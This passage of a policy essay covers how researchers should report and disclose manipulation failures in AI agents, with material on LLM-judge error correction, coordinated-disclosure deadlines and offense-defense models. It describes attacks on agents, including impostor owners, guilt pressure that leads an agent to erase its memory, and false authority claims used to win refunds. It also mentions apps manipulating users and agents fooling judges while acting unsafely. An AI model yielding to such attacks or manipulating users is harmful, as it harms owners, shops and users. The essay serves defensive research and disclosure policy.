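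But the auditor has to trust that the logs are complete. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. They consider the top two levels unfeasible at present. Their proposal is also meant for leading developers, so it wouldn't cover a kitchen equipment shop.

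Held-out test sets have a narrower use, which is to check whether a repair works. Suppose that after retraining, the refund agent pays in 4 of the 100 conversations that the researcher gave the developer and in 18 of the 100 that she kept. The agent has then learned to resist the conversations the developer received and little else. SecureBio regularly compares models' results on its shared and private tasks to catch such mismatches. This kind of comparison cannot confirm the researcher's original claim, because she produced both sets of conversations. If she set up the agent unrealistically, both sets have the same fault.

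ISED also suggests publishing synthetic examples that resemble the withheld ones. These show readers what the researcher means by a false claim of authority, so they can judge whether her definition is too broad, but not whether her real conversations fit it. Safe examples are also harder to write for persuasion than for weapons. An invented question about a weapon can have the right format and harmless content, but a convincing imitation of a successful lie may also work. The researcher would have to test her examples on the agent before publishing them, and they might still work on a different agent.

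Standard reporting fields make omissions visible. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which sets a precedent in a field where much of the content is too dangerous to publish. Evaluators currently omit even harmless details. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed for reproduction, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing the temperature, so caution is a poor explanation for omitting it.

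Useful fields for a manipulation rate would include the number of attempts, how many the researcher discarded, what tools the agent had, what counted as a failure and who decided. A researcher who fills them all in has made a precise claim, but readers still have only her word that it is true.

### When another model did the grading

Anyone with access to payment records can count an agent's refund failures, but someone has to read the conversation to decide whether an agent's pressure on a customer amounted to manipulation. Researchers with thousands of conversations often give this job to another language model, known as an LLM judge. In *CogManip* (2026), for example, an LLM judge scored 13,000 samples, and the researchers used its scores to compare 13 models.

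A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of manipulative conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, an imperfect judge generally produces a biased rate, but researchers can estimate both quantities from a sample that people have also labelled. If *q*₁ is the sensitivity, *q*₀ the specificity and *θ* the true rate, the judge will flag a share

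*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*),

and solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 85 percent flags 24 percent of a sales agent's conversations. The true rate is then (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 12 percent, which is half the flagged rate. If the specificity were 95 percent, the true rate would be about 22 percent.

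The human-labeled sample also has to be large enough. If it contains only 100 honest conversations and the judge wrongly flags 15, the 95 percent confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 9 to 23 percent. Even if the judge's sensitivity is exactly 90 percent, the true manipulation rate could then be anywhere from about 1 to 18 percent.

A researcher can publish all these figures without revealing any working detail. The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) covers whether a rate is raw or corrected, how well the judge performs, and whether the researchers checked its performance separately for each model they compare. Separate checks matter because a judge may misclassify one model's outputs more often than another's. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

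*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how much a reader can learn from such information. The researchers checked their judge on 499 model messages, using 5,401 annotations by crowd workers and others by experts. Their experiments covered public policy, finance and health, but they reported manipulation rates only for public policy because they had validated the judge only on conversations about that subject. Readers can see where the judge was validated, but they still have to trust the annotators' idea of manipulation.

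Some of the other remedies are less effective when the result is a rate based on a judge's grades than when it is a count of refunds. A trusted body that reruns the same judge will repeat the judge's bias, so it needs people to read a sample of the conversations. A held-out set has the same problem if the same judge grades both halves.

An evaluator might also withhold the judge's instructions to protect the test, even though they would be of no use to a swindler. ISED and Qi and colleagues both want evaluators to disclose these instructions so that readers know what the judge was looking for. But Qi and colleagues also warn that agents can learn to satisfy a judge with plausible explanations while acting unsafely.

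Zaman and colleagues used no judges and scored every setting with fixed rules. In the sales setting, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions, and a program compared each answer with the product's true record. Anyone who applies the rule to the same conversations will get the same count, though the count may not measure manipulation. In the shared-resource game, a player's score rose with every token it kept, whether or not it had misled anybody.

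### Whether an outline is enough for a swindler

Critics also argue that selective disclosure reveals too much. A swindler who knows that falsely claiming authority works on a refund agent, and how often, knows what kind of lie to try and that it is worth trying. He can then ask a language model for a hundred versions of it. ISED acknowledges this risk when it tells evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information they share.

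The objection leads to a dilemma, because an outline detailed enough for an honest researcher to replicate the finding may also be detailed enough for a swindler to use, and cutting enough detail to stop the swindler may also stop the researcher.

Supporters can reply that withholding the wording hinders a swindler more than an honest researcher. The failed impersonations in *Agents of Chaos* suggest that someone who knows a tactic but not its wording still has work to do. If a swindler's own version succeeds in 5 percent of attempts instead of 20, his chance of at least one refund in ten attempts falls from 89 to 40 percent, and the shop has more failed attempts to notice. The researcher can ask the shop for a test copy of its agent and run thousands of conversations without anyone blocking her.

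This reply works for an agent that only the shop can run, provided the shop watches for repeated attempts. It fails for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, because a scammer can install one and practise in private. The researcher would then have to publish a vaguer outline and leave replication to a trusted body. ISED seems to accept this limit, since it asks evaluators to enable replication only "where feasible".

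### From weapons to persuasion

ISED's examples of dangerous material come mostly from weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks, and its reasons don't all carry over to manipulation.

Its reason for withholding dangerous datasets hardly applies to the refund agent. Instructions for making a weapon contain rare knowledge that could be used to kill many people, whereas people have long lied to shops to get refunds, and the agent can lose at most £150 at a time.

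The reason for withholding adversarial insights also applies well to agents that outsiders manipulate. A jailbreak and a swindler's message are both text that gets a model to break its rules. In both cases the wording can matter, and the same wording may work on several models. The possible harm depends more on the agent's tools than on the text. The same false claim of authority might cost a shop £150 and cost far more for a company whose agent controls its e-mail, so a researcher has to consider the most powerful agent her transcript might work on.

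This guidance carries over badly to agents that manipulate people. It assumes that the public includes attackers and that the developer will use a detailed report to make the system safer. If a companion app pressures users to stay, following the guidance would hide the messages from those users and give the most detail to a company that may profit from the pressure. The research organisation Transluce also treats manipulation by a model separately from security vulnerabilities in its disclosure policy.

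Tests for manipulation are as open to contamination as any others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network NAAIMES, recommends keeping test questions or answers private and checking automated grading against human judgments. But it excludes tests of agents, adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and almost every test for manipulation failures falls into at least one of these categories. AISI says the network will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

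## The case for telling the developer first

Even if a researcher withholds the transcripts, swindlers who hear that a refund agent gives in to false claims of authority can still try making them. If she announces the agent's 20 percent failure rate without warning the shop first, the shop learns of it at the same time as everyone who wants to exploit it. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the shop and the model's developer privately, gives them a limited time to act, and publishes when that time is up. This has long been the practice in software security, and supporters want researchers to treat social agents similarly.

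### From private report to publication

In software security, the finder first sends a private report to the vendor, the company or project that makes the faulty program. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre's staff analyse the report, try to verify it and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they try to reach the vendor and start planning publication.

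The vendor then reproduces the flaw and rates its severity. The rating helps the vendor decide what to repair first, since it may have more reports than its engineers can handle at once. Severity can also change the publication date. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, an especially serious threat, or evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, will probably shorten the wait, while a repair that requires changing a technical standard will lengthen it. Once the vendor has written, tested and released a patch, the finder or the coordinator publishes the details. CERT/CC credits the finder unless he prefers otherwise, and it prints the vendor's statement even when the vendor disputes the finding.

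CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in the products of Google and other companies, gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch under its *90+30 policy*. If the flaw is still unpatched on day 90, the team publishes the details that day. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. For a flaw patched on day 47, for example, it publishes on day 77. A vendor can ask for up to 14 more days to finish a patch, in which case the details come out on day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw against real users, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

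### Why vendors get a deadline

Some of those who find flaws let the vendor decide when the details can be published. According to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI privately reports flaws it finds in other people's software and usually publishes them only after the vendor consents.

Project Zero's researchers reported flaws privately to vendors for more than a decade before they adopted deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). The team sees growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws, which makes the delays matter more.

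Most vendors fix flaws on time when they have a deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, or 96.9 percent in total. No comparison group received the same reports without a deadline, so the deadline may not account for all of this result. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. Part of the speed may therefore come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported, and a graduate student who reports that a refund agent is easy to manipulate can't count on the same attention.

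Another reason CERT/CC doesn't wait for a fix before publishing is that, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to make the vendor act, and these disclosures often include working exploits. A known publication date gives these researchers a reason to hold off.

A deadline also has to apply to vendors the finder would rather not embarrass. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six flaws that had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

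### Transluce's two classes of flaw

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has adapted this procedure to AI. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which dates from 27 August 2026, reserves the routine of advance notice and a deadline for what it terms security vulnerabilities. Such a flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
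- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce will generally tell the developer first about a security vulnerability. Ordinary security holes generally count, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which are broadly applicable ways around a model's restrictions. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally tell the public within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. Transluce may also tell the developers of other systems that may share the flaw.

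Most problems that Transluce finds in how models behave belong to the other class, behavioral flaws. It names manipulation, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among them, along with subjects as different as hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. For these, Transluce sets no fixed period and doesn't promise the developer any notice. It decides case by case, on three questions:

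- Is there a reasonable, specific fix that the developer could feasibly make, or is the flaw an unsolved scientific problem?
- Is the provider likely to fix it during a reasonable notice period?
- Does keeping the flaw private in the meantime help or harm the public? Consumers who know about it might choose a safer product, for example.

Telling the developer first delays the warning to users, so the delay is justified only if someone uses the time to repair the flaw. If the developer cannot or will not repair it, 60 days of secrecy only spares the developer public attention.

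Transluce also lists five exceptions. It may withhold information that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, especially about models whose files anyone can download, because their developers can't patch copies people already have. It may keep back some of the text that triggered a flaw, to test whether a repair works. It may redact sensitive personal information. It may give no notice to developers who have no reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or who have a record of retaliating against researchers. Finally, a non-disclosure agreement signed in return for privileged access may prevent Transluce from following its policy, although it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

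The exceptions for harmful information and for testing repairs amount to selective disclosure. Coordinated disclosure determines who learns of a flaw and when, but the researcher still has to decide how much detail to publish when the disclosure period ends.

The exception for non-disclosure agreements weakens the policy most, because a developer can avoid the 60-day limit if Transluce agrees to confidentiality in exchange for access.

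### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. AEF-1 is a standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems. As Transluce describes it, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations. If it requires nothing more, an evaluator could comply whether it allowed developers 60 days or a year. But a published policy lets outsiders see when an evaluator departs from it.

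According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) identifies Conrad Stosz as chair of the Forum and head of governance at Transluce, so Transluce's policy is held to a standard from a body led by one of its own managers.

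In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks the AEF-1 standard's rules on conflicts of interest. He argues, among other things, that the standard can't address how the prospect of future access shapes current evaluations. That prospect could also affect disclosure, because an evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to grant a developer's request for more time.

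### Three failures, sorted by the policy

Transluce's definitions would sort three of the failures described earlier roughly like this:

| Failure | Exploitable by malicious actors | Specific fix | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys someone posing as its owner | Yes | Yes, an identity check outside the model | Security vulnerability |
| An agent yields to guilt | Yes | None known for the model | Behavioral flaw |
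| A companion app pressures a user to stay | No, its maker is the one who gains | Probably | Behavioral flaw |

In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent gave an impostor administrative access, which was clearly unintended. The program around the model can prevent this by comparing the sender's permanent account number with the owner's, so the model doesn't have to get better at detecting deception. An evaluator following the policy would therefore tell the agent's owner and the maintainers of OpenClaw first, and the public within 60 days.

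The classification can be disputed. Several earlier impersonation attempts didn't work, so the evaluator would have to show that the agent's failure is reproducible. The account check is also only a partial fix.

The agent that yielded to guilt did comparable damage, including to its own memory. The failure looks like a behavioral flaw, because no engineer can write a line of code that makes a language model indifferent to reproach. But the agent's owner could revoke its permission to delete its memory, which is a specific technical fix. The failure therefore counts as behavioral if the finder writes that "the agent gives in to guilt", but comes close to a technical flaw if the finder writes that "an outsider can get the agent to erase its memory". That choice of words may decide whether the developer is entitled to notice.

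Transluce's three questions limit the damage because they bring back the issue of whether a fix is possible. Under them, the owner should be told immediately, since he can change the permissions that day. The model developer is unlikely to fix the weakness within a few weeks, so there is little reason to delay a public warning about the kind of pressure involved. The evaluator could withhold the exact wording under the exception for harmful information.

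No outsider is abusing the companion app, so it does not meet the test of exploitation by malicious actors. Telling the developer first looks sensible on the question of a fix, because the wellness app Flourish managed without such pressure. The other two questions favour immediate publication. A developer that profits from the messages may be slow to change them, and during an embargo users would keep receiving messages they might have learned to recognise. Publication would not help swindlers. It may also help consumers less than Transluce hopes, since the most effective tactic did not noticeably put people off in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Even so, a developer that did not know how its app behaved can fix it just as well after publication, though with some embarrassment.

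### Several parties and one deadline

Project Zero's rules assume a vendor that can write a patch, but even with ordinary software, writing the patch is often not enough to protect users. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap". A chip maker, for instance, may have a fix ready while the phone makers that use its chips haven't yet built it into their products. The flaw remains on users' phones until the update arrives.

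Agents have a similar chain, running from the model developer through a framework such as OpenClaw to the deployer. A shop may keep an old version of the model for months because a new one might misread its instructions. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can shorten this delay by replacing the old version for everyone, but owners of OpenClaw agents have to install OpenClaw updates themselves.

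Unlike a phone maker, the kitchen equipment shop doesn't have to wait for anybody upstream, because it can lower its refund limit the same afternoon. If the researcher told only the model developer and kept quiet for 60 days, she would be hiding the problem from the party that can act fastest. Transluce promises notice to "affected system developers" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a shop that writes instructions for a rented model counts as one.

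A researcher can easily tell one shop about a weakness, but if the weakness lies in a model that thousands of shops rent, the researcher doesn't know who they are. The model developer does, but a confidential letter to thousands of customers won't stay confidential.

Project Zero is testing a compromise. Since July 2025, it has announced the vendor, the affected product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice contains no technical details, and Willis calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A similar notice about a language model would let every shop that uses it tighten its limits while the developer works on a repair. Swindlers would learn little from it, since they already know that models can be manipulated. A notice naming one small shop would be riskier, because it would give swindlers a specific target and they need no special skill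 to start trying.

Competing developers' models often share weaknesses, so a finder who informs only one company may leave the others exposed. Software security organizations differ on how widely to share reports. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products aren't vulnerable. Project Zero by default doesn't share reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include.

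Deadlines tend to slip when many companies have to act together. When Google's Project Zero team counted, its deadlines had been extended in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processors from several manufacturers. If manipulation failures often affect several developers' models, such extensions could become routine. A finder can avoid waiting for the slowest company by setting one deadline for all of them at the start and telling each that the others have been told about the failure.

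### When to start and stop the clock

Project Zero's timetable depends on the day a patch becomes available, but for a manipulated agent there may be no such day. Suppose retraining cuts the refund agent's failure rate from 20 percent to 3 percent. The developer may call that a fix, but the researcher may point out that a swindler who tries thirty times still has a 60 percent chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.97³⁰). They would have to agree beforehand on what failure rate counts as fixed.

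The seven-day rule for flaws under attack is also hard to apply, because a manipulator's messages look like ordinary customer service chats and the researcher can't tell from outside whether swindlers already use her method. The shop can find out by searching its refund records, so she needs its cooperation, but it may not want to tell her that it has been losing money.

Two of Project Zero's arguments for publishing details are also weaker here. It publishes soon after a fix partly because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, so secrecy protects little. They can't do that when a model runs on the developer's servers, because they see only its answers. Project Zero also argues that revealing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover one component of an attack and leave them a lot of work. But a transcript of someone manipulating an agent into giving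 a refund may already contain everything an attacker needs.

The difference becomes serious when a vendor refuses to fix something. Project Zero then publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the vendor's response, which discourages vendors from dismissing reports lightly. If the refund researcher followed this rule and the developer admitted it could not fix the weakness, she would have to release transcripts that still worked. Transluce avoids this by publishing the flaw while reserving the right to withhold the dangerous part.

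### Rating the severity of a manipulation

A shop and a model developer also need a way to decide which reports to handle first. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a first framework in November 2026 for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The ratings are based on the capability a jailbreak unlocks, the scope of that capability, and how easily others could discover and use the jailbreak.

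Manipulation would only partly fit a comparable scale. Ease of use and ease of discovery would carry over without much trouble, since giving a false name or reproaching an agent requires no equipment. The capability unlocked is a poorer fit, because a swindler who persuades the refund agent gains up to £150 but learns nothing he could use to attack a power station.

Financial loss seems a more natural measure, since the shop can multiply its average loss per attempt by the number of attempts it expects. But the same lie could do far more damage to a company whose agent has more powerful tools. Kumari reports that Microsoft wants people to judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. This suits deployers, who know what their own agents can do. But the model developer would face a different rating for every customer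 and would probably have to work from the worst plausible one.

The severity of flaws in companion apps is even harder to rate. An extra minute or so of chat is trivial for one person on one evening, but perhaps not for a lonely teenager every night. Project Zero rarely disagrees with software makers about how severe a flaw is, whereas a researcher and a companion app's maker might disagree about whether an app pleading with a user to stay is a flaw at all.

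### Researchers without legal protection

To report a flaw privately, a researcher usually has to tell a company who she is and that she has broken its product. The software security industry developed reporting channels, legal protections and cash rewards for people who do this. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for comparable protection for outside evaluators of AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe models.

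The usual proposal is a safe harbor, a company's commitment not to punish research done in good faith. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal with a legal part, which would protect researchers from lawsuits and other reprisals, and a technical part, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Transluce gives developers some incentive to adopt a safe harbor by warning that it may not notify those without one before it publishes a flaw. But if Transluce publishes without notice, the developer's users may be exposed to the flaw before anyone has begun to repair it.

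Manipulation research needs this protection more than most security testing does. A software researcher can often attack a copy of a program on her own computer. The refund researcher has to lie to a shop's live agent to find out whether it yields to false authority, and if it does, she receives money for goods she never returned. A prosecutor might treat that as fraud. She needs both a safe harbor from the model developer, which could otherwise close her account, and permission from the shop, which the developer's safe harbor doesn't bind. Ideally, she would also have a test copy of the agent that can't pay out real money.

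A contract can stop a researcher from publishing as effectively as a threat can. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal implications of any non-disclosure agreement before they report a flaw. Evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that tensions over publishing findings already threaten those evaluators' independence. An evaluator who has signed away the right to publish can't enforce a 60-day limit, so she has to get the deadline into the contract before she starts testing.

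## Does published detail help attackers more than defenders?

When a disclosure deadline expires, the researcher with the refund agent still has to decide whether her transcripts would help swindlers more than the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to think about this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from software security, saying that malicious people would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these arguments often made sense for software but that no one had shown they held for AI.

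### Why software may be a special case

Publishing a method helps attackers only if they can use it and would not otherwise have had it. Those who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it. Finished material, such as a script, widens the zone because it takes less skill to use.

Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but their gain also depends heavily on whether a remedy exists, how many more people will look for one after publication, and how hard it is to get the remedy to everyone who needs it. These factors usually favor publishing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw by themselves, so publication helps them less.

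Publishing a security flaw works out badly for defenders when the flaw is in door locks. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand, building by building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

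Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and that habit is too useful to give up. Warning the public can also do harm, since people who learn to distrust what they read may stop believing true information. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

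Their reasoning fits agents that manipulate people, because a software patch can't make people harder to manipulate. It fits manipulated agents less well, because an owner can restrict what the agent may do even if its language model can still be deceived. Manipulated agents fall somewhere between software bugs and master-key systems, and the more damage those restrictions prevent, the closer they are to software bugs.

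A researcher may also think her decision makes no difference because somebody else will soon publish the same trick. Shevlane and Dafoe advise her to ask instead which decision she would want the whole field to make.

### A model of the trade-off

Three quantities capture most of the argument. Let *a* be the monthly number of successful abuses by people who would find the method anyway, *x* the extra monthly number that publication causes, and *t* the number of months until somebody repairs the agent. Publication lowers the total harm when

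(*a* + *x*) × *t*(published) < *a* × *t*(withheld).

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose swindlers make 200 attempts a month on the refund agent, and 5 percent succeed without help from a report, so *a* = 10. If the researcher stays silent and the repair takes 12 months, the agent pays 120 false refunds.

If she publishes only the finding, the success rate rises to 6 percent (*x* = 2), but public pressure leads the developer to finish the repair in five months. The total is 12 × 5 = 60. If she publishes full scripts, the success rate rises to 20 percent (*x* = 30), but the developer can test its repair with the scripts and finishes in four months. The total is 40 × 4 = 160.

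The order changes with the assumptions:

| Invented situation | Silence | Finding only | Full scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 120 | 60 | 160 |
| Tactic already common knowledge (*x* = 1 for either kind of publication) | 120 | 55 | 44 |
| No repair within 12 months | 120 | 144 | 480 |

If swindlers already know the tactic, they learn almost nothing from the scripts, and publication helps defenders more because it speeds up the repair. If no repair comes, publication has no benefit in this model, and the scripts quadruple the number of false refunds.

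Solving the inequality for *x* gives the largest increase in abuse at which publication still beats silence:

*x* < *a* × (*t*(withheld) / *t*(published) − 1).

In the base case, the limit is 14 extra abuses a month for the finding and 20 for the scripts. But publishing the scripts is better than publishing the finding alone only if they cause fewer than 5 extra abuses a month, because they speed up the repair by just one month.

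The answer also depends heavily on how common the abuse already is. With the base case's repair times and values of *x*, publishing the scripts does less harm than publishing the finding alone once *a* exceeds 110, because repairing the agent a month earlier prevents more abuses than the scripts add. People who disagree about how common the abuse is can therefore reach opposite conclusions about full publication.

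The formula's most serious gap is that it ignores users who avoid a product once they have been warned. Suppose that publishing the finding adds 2 abuses a month but also persuades a fifth of the potential victims to stop using the product, so that *a* falls from 10 to 8. Over 12 months without any repair, the total is (8 + 2) × 12 = 120, the same as under silence. If more users leave, publishing results in fewer abuses than silence. For a companion app that pressures people to stay, prompting users to leave may be the main benefit of publishing.

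The formula also counts a £150 refund the same as a leak of someone's bank details. It leaves out one benefit of publication, which is that shops can take precautions before the repair, and one risk, which is that the scripts might work on other companies' agents.

### Attacks after software disclosures

The best data on how attackers respond to publication come from software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws that finders announced to everyone at once with flaws they disclosed through limited channels. Its data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to an LSE blog post, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2016).

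Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner. In the model's terms, publication raised *x* and shortened *t*, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving the total number of attacks about the same. Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many other flaws came out, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff.

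However, an alert can record a failed attempt, so equal numbers of alerts need not mean equal harm. The finders chose how to disclose each flaw, so the flaws they announced to everyone may have differed from the rest. Ransbotham and Mitra also inferred that firms had put countermeasures in place faster from the fact that the attacks ended earlier.

The model treats *a* as constant, but secrets tend to get out, so *a* may rise over time. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell rapidly. If *a* starts at 10 in the invented example and grows by one each month, a year's silence leads to 186 abuses instead of 120. Publishing full scripts would result in 166, and publishing the finding alone would result in 70. A growing *a* therefore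 makes silence look worse, but publishing full scripts still leads to more abuses than publishing the finding alone.

Arora and colleagues also found that patching a flaw nobody had published caused a spike in attacks, whereas patching a known flaw reduced them. Attackers presumably learned where to look from the patch. That is less of a risk with a model that runs on the developer's servers.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts an older result that both sides could cite. Researchers identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Secrecy had evidently kept the flaws from most attackers, though not all. The multiple is so large partly because attackers can make only a few attacks while keeping a flaw secret, so the starting volume was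 low.

Few studies separate the effect of publishing a flaw from the effect of publishing code that exploits it. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) cites evidence that the existence of a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates the flaw, predicts attacks much better than the flaw's official severity score. Researchers may prefer to write code for flaws that are worth attacking, so this doesn't prove that the code causes the attacks.

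In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) describes public exploit code and real attacks as only loosely linked. Many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and many attackers use unpublished code. Mosk studied 13 large American organisations that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. After the programme began in April 2026, these organisations more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which could not use the model.

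If every disclosure had given attackers a useful method, attacks should have increased too. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large firms outside China, and the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 percent. Mosk attributes this to defenders finding flaws that attackers had not yet found.

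The one-month window weakens the Chinese comparison because it misses many attacks on Chinese products. Evidence of these attacks appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the American group. More importantly for social agents, the programme changed how many flaws the organisations disclosed, but the comparison did not test the effect of the amount of detail in each disclosure. An organisation that finds a flaw in its own software also usually has a fix ready when it announces the flaw. The result is therefore encouraging for publishing a finding after a repair, but it helps little in deciding whether to release scripts for an agent that is still vulnerable.

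The dates used in such studies can also be unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7 percent. Most of the exploitation dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack. In their first measurement, 40 percent of the exploitation dates were wrong because a data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. A study that used those dates to test whether published code leads to attacks would have counted publication itself as an attack.

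Withholding code can also slow down defenders, although it's unclear by how much. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), 36 percent of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology provided no usable code. Defenders then have to rebuild the attack from its description. The delay may benefit attackers who already have a working version, but other attackers have to rebuild it too.

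### What persistence can achieve without a script

For manipulation, *a* depends partly on how far an attacker gets by just trying again. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simplified simulation of New York, where 150 agents travelled to assigned destinations while 100 adversaries tried to talk them into routes past billboards. The travellers could not tell who was an adversary. All the agents started from Qwen3-4B, a small, freely available language model, and the team retrained them over ten rounds on examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour.

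In every round, the travellers rejected more than 90 percent of the adversaries' suggestions when they heard them. Yet even in the safest round, 70.7 percent of travellers visited a billboard. The researchers then analysed 1,500 journeys and found that 84.6 percent of the travellers that first rejected a malicious suggestion later succumbed to manipulation. Susceptibility was 56.6 percent among travellers that had one contact with an adversary and 94.8 percent among those that had several.

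These results support the argument that a persistent attacker may not need a transcript. They also show how a published rate can mislead. A shop owner told only that the shop's agent rejects nine in ten false claims might feel safe, although a swindler can make ten claims in one conversation. A useful report would give the rate for the whole conversation and the number of attempts the attacker made.

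But persistence may explain less of the difference than it appears to. The researchers did not assign the number of contacts at random. A traveller that is already lost may wander for longer, meet more adversaries and pass more billboards. The susceptibility measure counts every traveller that visits a billboard, so it may include some that got there without persuasion. Manipulations are also difficult to count. When three language models rated how susceptible individual travellers had been, they agreed only weakly, scoring 0.204 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although the team did not treat these ratings as firm evidence.

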